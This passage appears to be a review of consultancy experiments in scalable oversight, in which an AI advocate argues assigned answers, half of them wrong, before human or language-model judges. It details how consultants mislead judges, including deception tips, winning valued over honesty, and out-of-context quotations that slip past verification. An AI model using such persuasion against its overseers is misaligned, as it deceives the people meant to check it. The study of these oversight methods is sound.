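# How human and language-model judges fare against a persuasive lone AI advocate

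## How a lone advocate is tested, and when it leaves a judge worse off

Consultancy is an experimental protocol for studying how well a less informed judge can decide whether to believe a more informed AI. One AI, the consultant, argues for one of two answers to a question. The judge, a person or another language model, can usually question the consultant before picking an answer. In assigned consultancy, the version most often studied, the experimenter chooses the answer the consultant defends, which is wrong in half of all cases. The protocol is part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check.

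Researchers study this problem because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced consultancy, points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training rewards a model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) adds that human feedback can keep serving its purpose only if it stays accurate once AI systems reach and pass expert level.

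The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale in ordinary chatbot use. Someone who asks a chatbot a question, reads its argument and asks a follow-up or two is in the judge's position. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes this kind of review as having the structure of consultancy.

To test a lone advocate, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. They therefore either hide information from the judge or use a less capable model as the judge.

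### The protocol

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested consultancy with both people and models as judges. The experimenter took a question with two candidate answers, one correct and one incorrect, and assigned one to the consultant. The consultant received the rules, its answer and the transcript so far, planned in a private scratchpad, and then wrote an argument of up to 300 words. The judge read the argument and asked the consultant a question, which it answered in the next round. After three rounds the judge gave a verdict. Human judges gave a probability between 5% and 95%, excluding 50%, so every verdict favoured one side. Michael and colleagues instead let the judge decide when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

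The judge does not have to be the one who asks the questions. In what Khan and colleagues call static consultancy, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and a human judge read the transcript and decided. In the interactive version, the human judge both asked the questions and decided.

Judges are warned that the advocate may be wrong. Kenton and colleagues told their model judges that the consultant might be defending either the correct or incorrect answer, and told the consultant that winning mattered more than absolute honesty. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the judge is also prompted to probe any reasoning it believes is flawed and to point out inconsistencies.

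The consultant isn't told whether its side is the true one. Khan and colleagues tried giving incorrect advocates separate instructions, with tips on deception, but judges became more accurate, usually because the model's arguments included an admission that it was defending the wrong answer. That gain came from the advocate's behavior and revealed little about the judge, so they went back to identical prompts for both sides.

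### The reading task and the quotation tool

All three main studies draw on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that Pang and colleagues published in 2022. The consultancy experiments use its questions about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, which have a median length of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Crowdworkers wrote the questions after reading a whole story. Other workers then tried to answer them, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the text. Khan and colleagues kept the questions that every untimed reader but fewer than half of the timed readers got right, so that the answers could be found in the story but not easily by skimming it. Of the four options for each question, they kept the correct one and the "best distractor", the wrong answer that untimed readers had judged most plausible.

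The consultant reads the story and the judge does not. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge does little to close this information gap. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's initial probability was between 45% and 55%. They also warned that a model judge's training data might include these public-domain stories. Khan and colleagues checked for this by giving model judges only the question and the two answers. The models scored 48%, which gives no sign that they had memorized the plots.

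A judge who cannot read the story needs some protection against invented evidence. Khan and colleagues had consultants put each quotation between tags. A program then looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks the quotation as verified or unverified for the judge, who is told to distrust unverified quotations. Because the program checks only wording, a consultant can still quote a genuine sentence out of context, or omit one that would undermine its case, and have every quotation marked as verified. Even so, Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to set-ups with verifiable evidence, since without it an incorrect advocate could make up a rival story that the judge would have no way to expose.

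A judge can be weak even when no text is hidden from it. Kenton and colleagues also used questions in mathematics, logic and science, where the judge sees the same material as the advocate but is often a less capable model.

### Why the consultant is wrong half the time, and why debate is the comparison

Michael and colleagues designed assigned consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a model may drift into misleading its raters during training. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter orders the model to mislead. The even split between right and wrong answers also keeps the judge from scoring well by always agreeing. If the consultant were right 80% of the time, a judge could score 80% that way without weighing the arguments.

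Having the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time makes the test less realistic, and Kenton and colleagues concede that it probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They also examined open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would choose.

Debate adds a second AI, which argues for the other answer before the same judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one. Consultancy is the same setup without the opponent, so studies often compare the two. If the question, the judge and the starting odds are the same in both, a difference in accuracy should come from the opponent. The amount of text also has to match. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both allowed a consultant twice the length per round that each debater got. Kenton et al. limited both consultants and debaters to 150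 words a turn, so a judge could get up to twice as much argument in a debate as in a consultancy.

### The arithmetic of following

With the consultant right in exactly half of the cases, a judge's accuracy depends on two numbers. Let *c* be the share of cases in which the judge adopts the consultant's answer when the consultant is correct, and *f* the share in which the judge adopts it when the consultant is incorrect. These are the following rates. Against a correct consultant the judge is right by following, and scores *c*. Against an incorrect one the judge is right only by refusing, and scores 1 − *f*. The average of the two is

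accuracy = (*c* + 1 − *f*) / 2

Khan and colleagues compute consultancy accuracy as the mean of judges' scores against correct consultants and against incorrect ones. The averaging was necessary for their human judges because random assignment gave some of them more incorrect consultants than others.

The difference *c* − *f* is the judge's discrimination, or how much more often it follows correct consultants than incorrect ones. Accuracy is 50% plus half of that difference. A judge that always follows the consultant has *c* and *f* both at 100% and scores 50%, as does a judge that never follows. Being more reluctant to believe consultants therefore improves accuracy only if it lowers *f* more than *c*.

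Whether the consultant did the judge any good depends on one more quantity, the judge's unaided accuracy *u*, meaning the share of questions it gets right with no AI argument and no source text. Papers call this the naive or direct-answer baseline. The consultant helps only if (*c* + 1 − *f*) / 2 is greater than *u*, which rearranges to

*c* − *f* > 2*u* − 1

A consultant can more easily harm a judge who knows more at the outset. If the judge can only guess, *u* is 50% and the threshold is zero, so any discrimination is an improvement. The judge needs 20 points of discrimination to break even when *u* is 60%, and 60 points when *u* is 80%.

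In an invented example, a judge answers 60% of questions correctly alone. With a consultant, the judge follows its advice 90% of the time when the consultant is correct and 80% of the time when it is incorrect. If the consultant is correct half the time, the judge's accuracy is (90 + 100 − 80) / 2, or 55%. The judge does respond to the quality of the arguments, since it follows correct advice 10 points more often than incorrect advice, but its accuracy is still 5 points lower than without help.

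It is tempting to blame that loss on persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues measure persuasiveness by win rate, which for a consultant is how often the judge picks its answer, averaged over correct and incorrect assignments. Here are three invented consultants before the same judge, whose unaided accuracy is 60%:

| *c* | *f* | Average following rate | Discrimination | Accuracy | Against 60% alone |
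|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 85% | 10 points | 55% | 5 points worse |
| 100% | 70% | 85% | 30 points | 65% | 5 points better |
| 35% | 25% | 30% | 10 points | 55% | 5 points worse |

The consultants in the top two rows are equally persuasive, but the first harms the judge and the second helps. The consultant in the bottom row fails to persuade the judge in most cases, yet does as much harm as the first. Persuasiveness therefore doesn't determine whether a consultant harms the judge, except when it is very high. A consultant whose average following rate is 95% must persuade the judge in at least 90% of the cases where it argues for the wrong answer, which caps the judge's accuracy at 55%. For the judge in the table, any average above 90% guarantees that the consultant leaves it worse off.

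When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the consultant, human judges were right in 74% of cases where it argued for the correct answer and 87% where it argued for the incorrect one. So *c* was 74%, *f* was 13%, and discrimination was 61 points. When skilled human debaters took the same role, *f* was 40%, so GPT-4 in 2023 was a poor advocate for false answers. The judges came from the same pool both times, which shows that a following rate depends on the consultant as well as the judge.

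Consultancy sometimes leaves real judges worse off. Kenton and colleagues tested college-level questions that combine text with images, using Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as both consultant and judge. No text was hidden from the judge, so it could use its own knowledge to answer, and a consultant could lower its accuracy. They report that the judge did significantly worse after a consultancy than when it answered alone.

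The formula counts verdicts but not confidence, which can also be misplaced. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) followed people judging claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views who started and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after a consultancy and 9.9% after a debate. Michael and colleagues scored judges on the probability they gave to the correct answer, less the penalty for extra rounds. By that measure, the average judge in a consultancy would have scored higher by tossing a coin at the start, even though accuracy was 74% with human consultants and 80% with GPT-4.

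### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

A consultancy score can be set against the judge's unaided accuracy, against the same judge's score in debate, or against the score of a different kind of judge. The main results from Khan and colleagues allow all three:

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In this experiment, people scored 18 points higher with a consultant than unaided, and models scored 6 points higher. Debate, which adds an opponent, raised scores by a further 10 points for people and 22 for models. A finding that debate beats consultancy is therefore not evidence that consultancy harms judges. Only a comparison with unaided judges can show whether a consultant helps or harms them.

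The advantage of debate over consultancy also varies. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy when skilled humans argued, but found no significant difference when GPT-4 argued (78% and 80%). In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), switching from consultancy to debate lowered the error rate by 7.4 percentage points for judges from the Qwen3.5 family of models, but by only 1.2 points for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI.

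In the consultancy column, people lead models by 24 points in accuracy. The gap in discrimination looks wider still, with people at 56 points and models at 8. But people were already 12 points ahead without a consultant, so half of their lead in accuracy may have nothing to do with resisting an advocate. Even that subtraction is rough, because people's unaided score comes from a separate batch of 24 questions and their consultancy score from a test set of 47. The questions had to differ because a person cannot come to the same question fresh twice. The model judges also date from the winter of 2023–24, and much stronger ones now exist.

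There are three competing views on how the two kinds of judge differ. The first is that people resist a lone advocate better than language models do. The second is that language models judge as well as people, or better. The third is that whether the judge is a person or a model matters less than the set-up, meaning what the judge can see, what the question is about, and who picks the advocate's side.

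## The case that people resist a lone advocate better than language models do

The main evidence for this view comes from Khan and colleagues, who had people and language models judge consultancies and debates on the same 47 test questions. Compared with judging unaided, having a consultant raised people's accuracy by 18 points, to 78%, and models' by 6 points, to 54%.

People led models by 12 points both unaided and in debates, but by 24 points in consultancies, where the judge heard only one side. This counts against the explanation that people were better judges in general, because a general advantage in reading transcripts or reasoning about plots should give them about the same lead in all three settings.

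The models could also understand the stories. A model judge with access to the full text answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, 44.5 points above its unaided score, and the consultant closed only about 13% of that gap. People's accuracy with the full text is less certain. Pang and colleagues found that readers with the full text scored 89% on the dataset's hard questions, and Khan and colleagues treat this as a lower bound for their own, more strictly filtered set. If people would score between 89% and 100% on that set with the full text, the consultant closed between 45% and 62% of their gap.

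Even the 6-point gain overstates how well the models did. A judge who always agrees with the advocate scores 50%, and the models beat that by only 4 points, while people beat it by 28.

### How the experiment ran

The consultant was GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo picked the one it rated most persuasive. Like the judge, this second copy could not see the story. The consultant could write up to 900 words over the three rounds.

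Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that supplies annotators, asking for fluent English and strong general reasoning, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week each person judged 24 easier questions, based on magazine articles, and saw the correct answer after every verdict. In the second week they judged 24 hard questions without seeing the answers, after which the researchers kept 21 of the 30. After five weeks of pilot experiments, the main test ran for four weeks and produced 953 judgements. These cover both forms of debate and both forms of consultancy, so only about half concern a lone advocate.

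People judged about as well in static consultancy, where a model questioned the advocate, as in interactive consultancy, where they asked the questions themselves. If their advantage over model judges had come from asking sharper questions, it should have shrunk when a model did the asking. It seems to come from how they weighed the answers, which supports the case that people resist a lone advocate better.

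The result for people looked much the same when the researchers pooled the 47-question test with seven earlier pilot experiments, which used different prompts, word limits and ways of selecting arguments. The test and pilots together produced 3,315 judgements.

### Confidence

A judge that cannot tell good advice from bad could still be useful if its confidence were low when it was likely to be wrong, because a supervisor could then set those verdicts aside. Khan and colleagues therefore compared the calibration of people and GPT-4-Turbo, meaning how well their confidence matched their accuracy. People entered a probability for each answer in steps of five percentage points. The researchers then gave GPT-4-Turbo the transcripts that people had judged and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the two answer labels.

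GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident under every protocol, most of all in consultancy. Discarding its less confident verdicts did not help much there, because even its most confident ones were often wrong. Whether a person or a model had questioned the consultant made little difference.

In both forms of debate, people were underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. Their calibration was worse in both forms of consultancy. An appendix contrasts overconfident models with underconfident people in general terms, but the main results report this only for debate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people remain underconfident when a lone advocate addresses them.

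Even the claim that people were better calibrated in debate needs some care, because it rests on the Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. A judge who always says 78% and is right 78% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.17, while an equally well-calibrated judge who always says 88% and is right 88% of the time scores 0.11. Some of the difference between protocols may therefore be due to people being right more often in debates.

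The comparison between people and the model is also uneven. Before the main experiments, the people did one to two hours of calibration exercises from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and the interface did not let them report confidence above 95%. GPT-4-Turbo had no practice and no cap. Khan and colleagues note that the base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to be an assistant, would have given better-calibrated probabilities, but they couldn't use it because it always chose the answer labeled A. The finding therefore shows that one assistant model was badly overconfident when confidence was measured by one method. It doesn't show whether people without calibration practice would have done better.

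### Trained people against untrained models

Khan and colleagues selected the 21 people by dropping everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, along with everyone whose written explanations were poor. They used these criteria because they did not want to choose judges by their correct answers, but they later found that ranking people by agreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. In effect, they had removed many of the weakest judges.

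The people who stayed had a lot of practice. Half of the 24 training questions were consultancies, so each person had judged about a dozen lone advocates and learned each time whether the advocate was right. They then made 2,362 judgements in the pilots, more than 100 per person, though without feedback.

The models got a different kind of help. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times, because with early versions the models accepted invented quotations as readily as genuine ones. But the models did not get worked examples with the correct verdicts, which would be the nearest equivalent to the people's first week. In a separate test, four such examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in debates by about 6 points. A similar gain in consultancy would remove about a quarter of people's 24-point lead. The gain might not carry over, though, because a judge of debates can learn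 to compare two cases and a judge of consultancies has only one.

Even among the selected 21, accuracy against incorrect consultants differed widely from person to person, though accuracy against correct consultants was about as uniform as accuracy in debates. Some of this variation must be luck, because each person met only about 11 incorrect consultants in the test. Still, the average of 78% may include some people who were hard to fool and others who were easy to fool.

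### Arguments chosen to persuade a model

The way the consultant's arguments were chosen may also have skewed the comparison. The 54% most likely belongs to GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of the four models that Khan and colleagues used as judges and the one they relied on for most of their other analyses. GPT-4-Turbo also chose which of the 16 versions of each argument the consultant would present. If it was also the judge, the arguments were selected to suit the model judge but not the human judges.

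This matters if different arguments persuade people and models, and there is some evidence that they do. The researchers gave advocates Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, based on how often they won debates before model judges. The consultant in the main test was rated 141. In a further experiment, people judged two weaker advocates, one based on Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and one based on GPT-3.5 (rated −60). The gap between these two was more than twice the gap between the Claude advocate and the main test's consultant, yet people's results with the two weaker advocates were nearly the same. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them.

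Selecting arguments this way lowers a model judge's accuracy in consultancy, so at least part of the 24-point lead could come from the selection. A fairer test would use people's preferences to choose the arguments that people see, or skip the selection for both kinds of judge. The first pilot skipped it, but used an older version of GPT-4 as the advocate and different questions, so it does not settle the matter.

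### Few questions, and different ones

The model's scores come from only 47 questions. If the questions are treated as independent, the unaided score has a standard error of roughly 7 points. Each question produced two consultancies, one for each answer, so the standard error of the 54% is lower, at about 5 points. Chance could easily produce a 6-point gain, but the 24-point lead in consultancy is too large for chance to explain. The doubling of the lead, from 12 points to 24, is much less certain because it depends on several of these noisy scores.

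Khan and colleagues also ran the model judges on a larger set of 400 questions. There too, judges did better with a consultant than alone, and better still with a debate. Consultancy scores barely differed between weaker and stronger judge models. These results make it unlikely that the model did poorly only because of the particular 47 questions used. However, no people judged the larger set, so it can't be used to measure how far they outperform the models.

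People's unaided score of 60% has a different weakness, because it comes from the separate batch of 24 questions, while the models' 48% comes from the test questions themselves. Although the batch drew 480 judgements, every judge would have benefited if its questions happened to be easy to guess. People's 12-point lead when answering alone may therefore partly reflect which questions they got.

The pilots give some idea of how far this could distort the 18-point gain, since each used its own batch of questions. People's accuracy in debates without judge questions ranged from 86% to 92% across all of these experiments, even though the advocates and prompts changed as well. Unaided scores may vary more, because a judge who can only guess is heavily influenced by how plausible the wrong answer sounds. Even so, the gain would vanish only if the 60% unaided score were far too low. It is safer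 to say that people gained a good deal from the consultant than that they gained three times as much as models.

The age of the model judges also matters. Khan and colleagues see the gap as a sign of the limits of models at the time.

### Newer judges and untrained people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* looks more closely at people without training and at a newer model. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the consultant, with three turns of up to 100 words. The 80 people who judged consultancies came from Prolific, a site that recruits participants for online studies, and each judged one consultancy. The model judge was Claude Sonnet 4. Every judge chose a statement and gave a confidence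 rating from 0 to 100 before and after the exchange.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 49% | 57 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 77% | 85 | 81 |

The 80 people did not become more accurate overall. More than two in five changed their minds, but 18 gave up a correct answer and 16 gave up a wrong one, so the changes almost cancelled out. The estimate is imprecise with so few people, but a rough 95% interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 12, which makes an 18-point gain like the one in the earlier experiment unlikely.

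Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer in only 15% of cases, but three-quarters of those changes were from right to wrong. Its loss of about 8 points was statistically significant, whereas the people's loss of 2.5 was not. This doesn't show that the people resisted better, because they started close to chance and had little knowledge for the consultant to undermine. By the break-even rule, a judge that is right 84% of the time alone needs 69 points of discrimination to avoid a loss, while one that is right 51% of the time needs fewer than 3.

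The confidence figures do not fit the earlier pattern. People's confidence rose by 16 points without their becoming more accurate, while the model became slightly less confident as its accuracy fell. A rating from 0 to 100 is not quite a probability, so the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy is only approximate, but the rise in their confidence is clear.

One result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* favours people. In a second set of runs, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4, as judge, to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. After a consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% in the runs with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% in those with a false one. Both sets of runs moved towards 50%, as they would if the model gave way to the consultant regardless of what it had believed. People who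 already held true or false beliefs did not converge, and both groups became slightly less accurate. But the researchers had also told the model, in the same prompt, to change its mind if it met strong reasons, so it may have been following that instruction.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* offers similar evidence about two other models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. Correct consultants raised the accuracy of both, and incorrect ones lowered it sharply. This shows that the consultants influenced the models' judgments. Showing that they influenced them too much would require comparing the size of the gains and losses with those of people judging the same claims.

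The two experiments with people differ in too many ways to say why the gain of 18 points disappeared. The Prolific participants had no training, the consultant was a much stronger model, the statements concerned real science rather than a story, and no program verified quotations. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that people can generally sense a false argument. In its experiments, people discussed questions with language models that argued for either a true or a false answer. When people had little confidence in their own answer, the false arguments persuaded them as well as the true ones did. False arguments did relatively worse only against people who were already confident of the truth. People were seldom both confident and right, since they gave just 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and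 45% of those answers were wrong.

A judge who has not read the story is normally in the low-confidence position, where true and false arguments worked equally well. Yet the people in Khan and colleagues' experiment followed correct consultants 56 points more often than incorrect ones. They must have relied on something other than prior knowledge, most likely their training and the verified quotations. The quotations alone cannot explain why people did better than the model judges, which saw the same quotations but used them far less effectively.

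## The case that language models judge as well as people, or better

The second view holds that language models judge at least as well as people on public controversies, where judges start with beliefs that may be wrong. By contrast, the people who resisted a lone advocate in Khan and colleagues' experiment had no opinion about the stories beforehand. The main support for the second view is a comparison from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, in which model judges were right 78.5% of the time and people 70.1%.

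Both figures come from debates, but the abstract of the published version omits this, so a reader could easily take them as a general comparison of the two kinds of judge. The experiment also tested consultancy, where people did much worse and the case for the models is harder to make.

### Judges who already had beliefs

The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and, after several rounds of filtering, kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The study calls the second group skeptical, but "doubters" is clearer because they doubted the scientific consensus, not necessarily the consultant.

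The judges assessed 121 claims from a fact-checking dataset, which experts had labelled by comparing the claims with journal articles. One claim was that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those with symptoms. The researchers used GPT-4o to help pick claims that a non-expert could believe to be either true or false, then matched claims to the topics each person had answered survey questions about.

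In each session, the judge first marked the claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. GPT-4o, the consultant, then argued for its assigned side over three rounds, and the judge replied in writing. After that, the judge decided again. The consultant could cite web pages that the researchers had collected for both sides, including misinformation sites, but the judge could not read those pages. There were 448 consultancies, each lasting about 11 minutes.

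This design measures unaided accuracy more cleanly than the reading experiments do, because the same person answers the same question before and after hearing the consultant. But people who have just committed to an answer may be more reluctant to change it.

### People gained nothing from the consultant

People were right about 61.4% of the claims before the consultancy and 60.0% after it. Judges abandoned a right answer in 85 sessions and a wrong one in 79. Chance could easily produce a difference of six sessions, so the consultant had no measurable overall effect on people's accuracy.

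The study reports accuracy separately according to whether the consultant was correct and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer. The following rates can be rebuilt from those results:

| Consultant | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge ended on the consultant's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Correct | Wrong | 83 | 75% |
| Incorrect | Right | 140 | 51% |
| Incorrect | Wrong | 90 | 81% |

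Overall, people followed correct consultants in 183 of 218 sessions (84%) and incorrect ones in 144 of 230 (63%). The difference between these rates, their discrimination, was 21 points, just under the 23 they needed to match their unaided accuracy.

Consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. They persuaded 75% of the judges who had started on the other side, compared with 51% when they argued for the wrong answer. But more people started with the correct answer than the wrong one, so consultants arguing for the wrong answer had more people to persuade. They converted 71 judges, while those arguing for the correct answer converted 62.

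When the consultant told people what they already believed, they hardly distinguished truth from falsehood, staying with a correct consultant 90% of the time and an incorrect one 81% of the time. The researchers write that disagreement, by contrast, "frequently triggers resistance", but their own counts give this little support, since judges who at first disagreed with the consultant ended up agreeing with it in 60% of sessions.

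### The two groups of believers

The overall result combines a loss in one group with a gain in the other:

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Followed correct | Followed incorrect | Discrimination | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% | 86% | 71% | 15 points | 27 points |
| Doubters | 59.3% | 64.3% | 82% | 53% | 29 points | 19 points |

The doubters followed correct consultants almost as often as the mainstream group did, but were much less likely to follow incorrect ones. The evidence is too weak to conclude that distrust of official science carries over into useful distrust of an AI. After allowing for political stance and familiarity with language models, the researchers estimate that the mainstream group's odds of being right after a consultancy were 0.70 times the doubters', with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.10. Because the interval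 includes 1, the result is compatible with no difference between the groups.

The mainstream group's loss is also less certain than it looks. Its members gave up a right answer in 52 sessions and a wrong one in 35. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve, and the true uncertainty is greater because each person judged several claims.

People with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. They went from wrong to right in about 15% of both. The opponent in a debate therefore helped this group by keeping them from abandoning correct answers.

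Some of that contribution may come from the judges, however. The debates came after the consultancies, and the researchers invited back only 51 of the 68 people, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their accuracy before the debates was 63.2%, only slightly above the full group's 61.4% before the consultancies, so they did not know much more about the claims. But they had more practice, and they may have been better at weighing an argument. In the published version, which adds climate claims, debate's advantage over consultancy ranges from 4% to 10% across the two topics.

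### Confidence was a weak defence

People who had been confident in a right answer were less likely to lose it, but they were far from safe. The researchers sorted first answers by confidence rating:

| Starting confidence | Right answers lost in consultancy | Right answers lost in debate | Wrong answers corrected in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 41% | 12% | 54% |
| 40–70 | 36% | 20% | 47% |
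| 70–100 | 27% | 13% | 42% |

Even in the top confidence band, more than a quarter of the people who started out right ended up wrong after a consultancy. More confident people mostly changed their answers less, whether the consultant argued for the right answer or the wrong one. From the bottom band to the top, the share of right answers lost fell by 14 points and the share of wrong answers corrected fell by 12.

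People's ratings also showed little sign that they had been misled. Their Brier score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a consultancy but improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate. Giving a rating of 50 every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than people's score after a consultancy.

These results are a serious argument against relying on people, because a model could match the human judges without being very good. The judges had passed several filters, knew from the nature of the task that the consultant might be wrong, and questioned it for three rounds. Yet they discriminated by 21 points, compared with 56 for the trained judges of the reading task, and ended up overconfident.

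### How the model judges did

The researchers ran the same protocols with GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B as judges. They also gave GPT-4o personas modelled on the human participants. Each persona listed one participant's age, education, income, politics, religion and answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. In one version the advocates knew the persona and had instructions to use it to their advantage, and in the other they knew nothing about the judge.

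The text states every judge's accuracy in debates. For consultancy, where the scores appear in a chart, it states only that Qwen did 19.0 points worse than in debates, that this was the largest such gap, and that every type of judge did better in debates. Those statements fix Qwen's score at 51.7% and set limits on the others:

| Judge | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.1% | 60.0% |
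| GPT-4o with a persona the advocates knew | 78.5% | Between 59.5% and 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the advocates did not know | 77.3% | Between 58.3% and 77.3% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% | Between 50.8% and 69.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.7% | 51.7% |

In consultancy, the persona judges scored at most two points below people and may have scored far higher. GPT-4o without a persona could have been clearly worse than people or clearly better. Qwen scored 8 points below people even though it had matched them in debates, so a judge's score in debates is a poor guide to how well it will do against a lone advocate.

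Qwen's 51.7% implies discrimination of only about 3 points. Correct consultants raised its accuracy and incorrect ones lowered it sharply, so it probably agreed with consultants too readily. *When does debate help a weak judge* found a similar tendency in model judges on one set of coding problems. Only 74% of the answers were correct, but the judges accepted 86% after a consultancy and 79% after a debate.

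GPT-4o judged better with a stronger consultant and worse with a weaker one, while the two consultants swayed Qwen equally.

GPT-4o's accuracy in judging debates rose by about 8 points when it was given personas, which is surprising because half of the personas gave it the beliefs of a doubter. Stricter instructions may explain some of the gain. The prompt for judges with personas also required them to count a point as verified only if it came with both a highlighted passage and a web address, and to challenge claims that lacked a citation. The prompt for judges without personas had no such rules, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the personas from the effect of the stricter instructions.

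Those rules are also weaker than they seem, because the judge could not open the web pages. In one published example, GPT-4o, given the persona of a doubter, judged the false claim that an early vaccine candidate had produced "little increase" in neutralizing antibodies. The consultant defended the claim while citing antibody levels 1.9 to 4.6 times those of recovered patients. The judge asked why that counted as little, and then asked for a benchmark. The consultant replied that another vaccine had done better, at 3.8 times the level of recovered patients, which is within the first vaccine's range. The judge accepted the claim as true.

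In another example, the consultant argued that the virus behind COVID-19 is a different species from the one behind the 2002–2003 SARS outbreak, even though it had placed both viruses within the same species group. The judge twice asked for a better citation, then wrongly sided with the consultant. The researchers picked these sessions to illustrate changes of belief, so the examples don't show how often such failures happen. In both, though, the model judge had asked a reasonable question and had the information it needed to catch the error.

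### Using models as stand-ins for people

Model judges are the only practical way to run thousands of consultancies, and several studies, including Kenton and colleagues', depend on them. Even if models and people reach similar accuracy, models may not be safe substitutes for people in experiments, because two judges can each be right 60% of the time while being right about different claims.

The researchers therefore measured how often a model reached the same verdict as a person. They reran every consultancy with a model as the judge, keeping the claim and the consultant's side the same. The models asked their own questions and received new answers instead of reading the human judges' transcripts, so some disagreements may reflect a different conversation rather than a different way of judging.

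The model agreed with people in 52.2% of consultancies when it had no persona and in 64.7% when it had one. With only two possible verdicts, a coin toss would agree with people about 50% of the time. But low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the model judged badly, because two people who were each right 60% of the time and made mistakes independently would agree only 52% of the time. The study does not report how often people agreed with one another, which would be the natural standard for comparison.

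People's verdicts were more predictable than that, though, and in a simple way. They ended on the consultant's side in 73% of sessions, so a program that always sided with the consultant would have matched them 73% of the time:

| Stand-in | All | Mainstream | Doubters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a persona | 52.2% | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona | 64.7% | 67.4% | 62.0% |
| Always side with the consultant | 73.0% | 78.4% | 67.4% |

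The crude rule beats the persona judges in both groups. It also shows that the plain model must have sided against the consultant in at least a fifth of the sessions, since otherwise the model would have agreed with people more often.

Some of the 12-point rise in agreement from personas may come from the model looking up the person's beliefs, rather than more closely imitating how the person weighed the consultant's argument. The researchers had matched the claims to the survey questions, and the persona included the person's survey answers. A model judging a claim about hydroxychloroquine, for example, had been told whether the person believed that the drug works.

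In debates, agreement between human and model judges was 67.9% without a persona and 66.1% with one. Both kinds of judge are right more often in debates than in consultancy, which raises agreement by itself, but only to about 58% if their mistakes are unrelated. People and models therefore seem to respond to debates in partly the same way. This makes a model judge a more defensible substitute for people in studies of debate than in studies of consultancy. If a lone advocate misleads model judges in an experiment, we can't assume that it would mislead people on the same questions, or that people would avoid being misled where the models did.

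### Whether the models already knew the answers

The strongest objection to this view is that the models may have scored well from memory. The claims concern published research on the most discussed scientific subject of recent years. The researchers had removed claims whose truth depended on the date, which left settled facts that a model can learn in training. GPT-4o was also both consultant and judge, so the consultant had no information that the judge lacked except the web pages.

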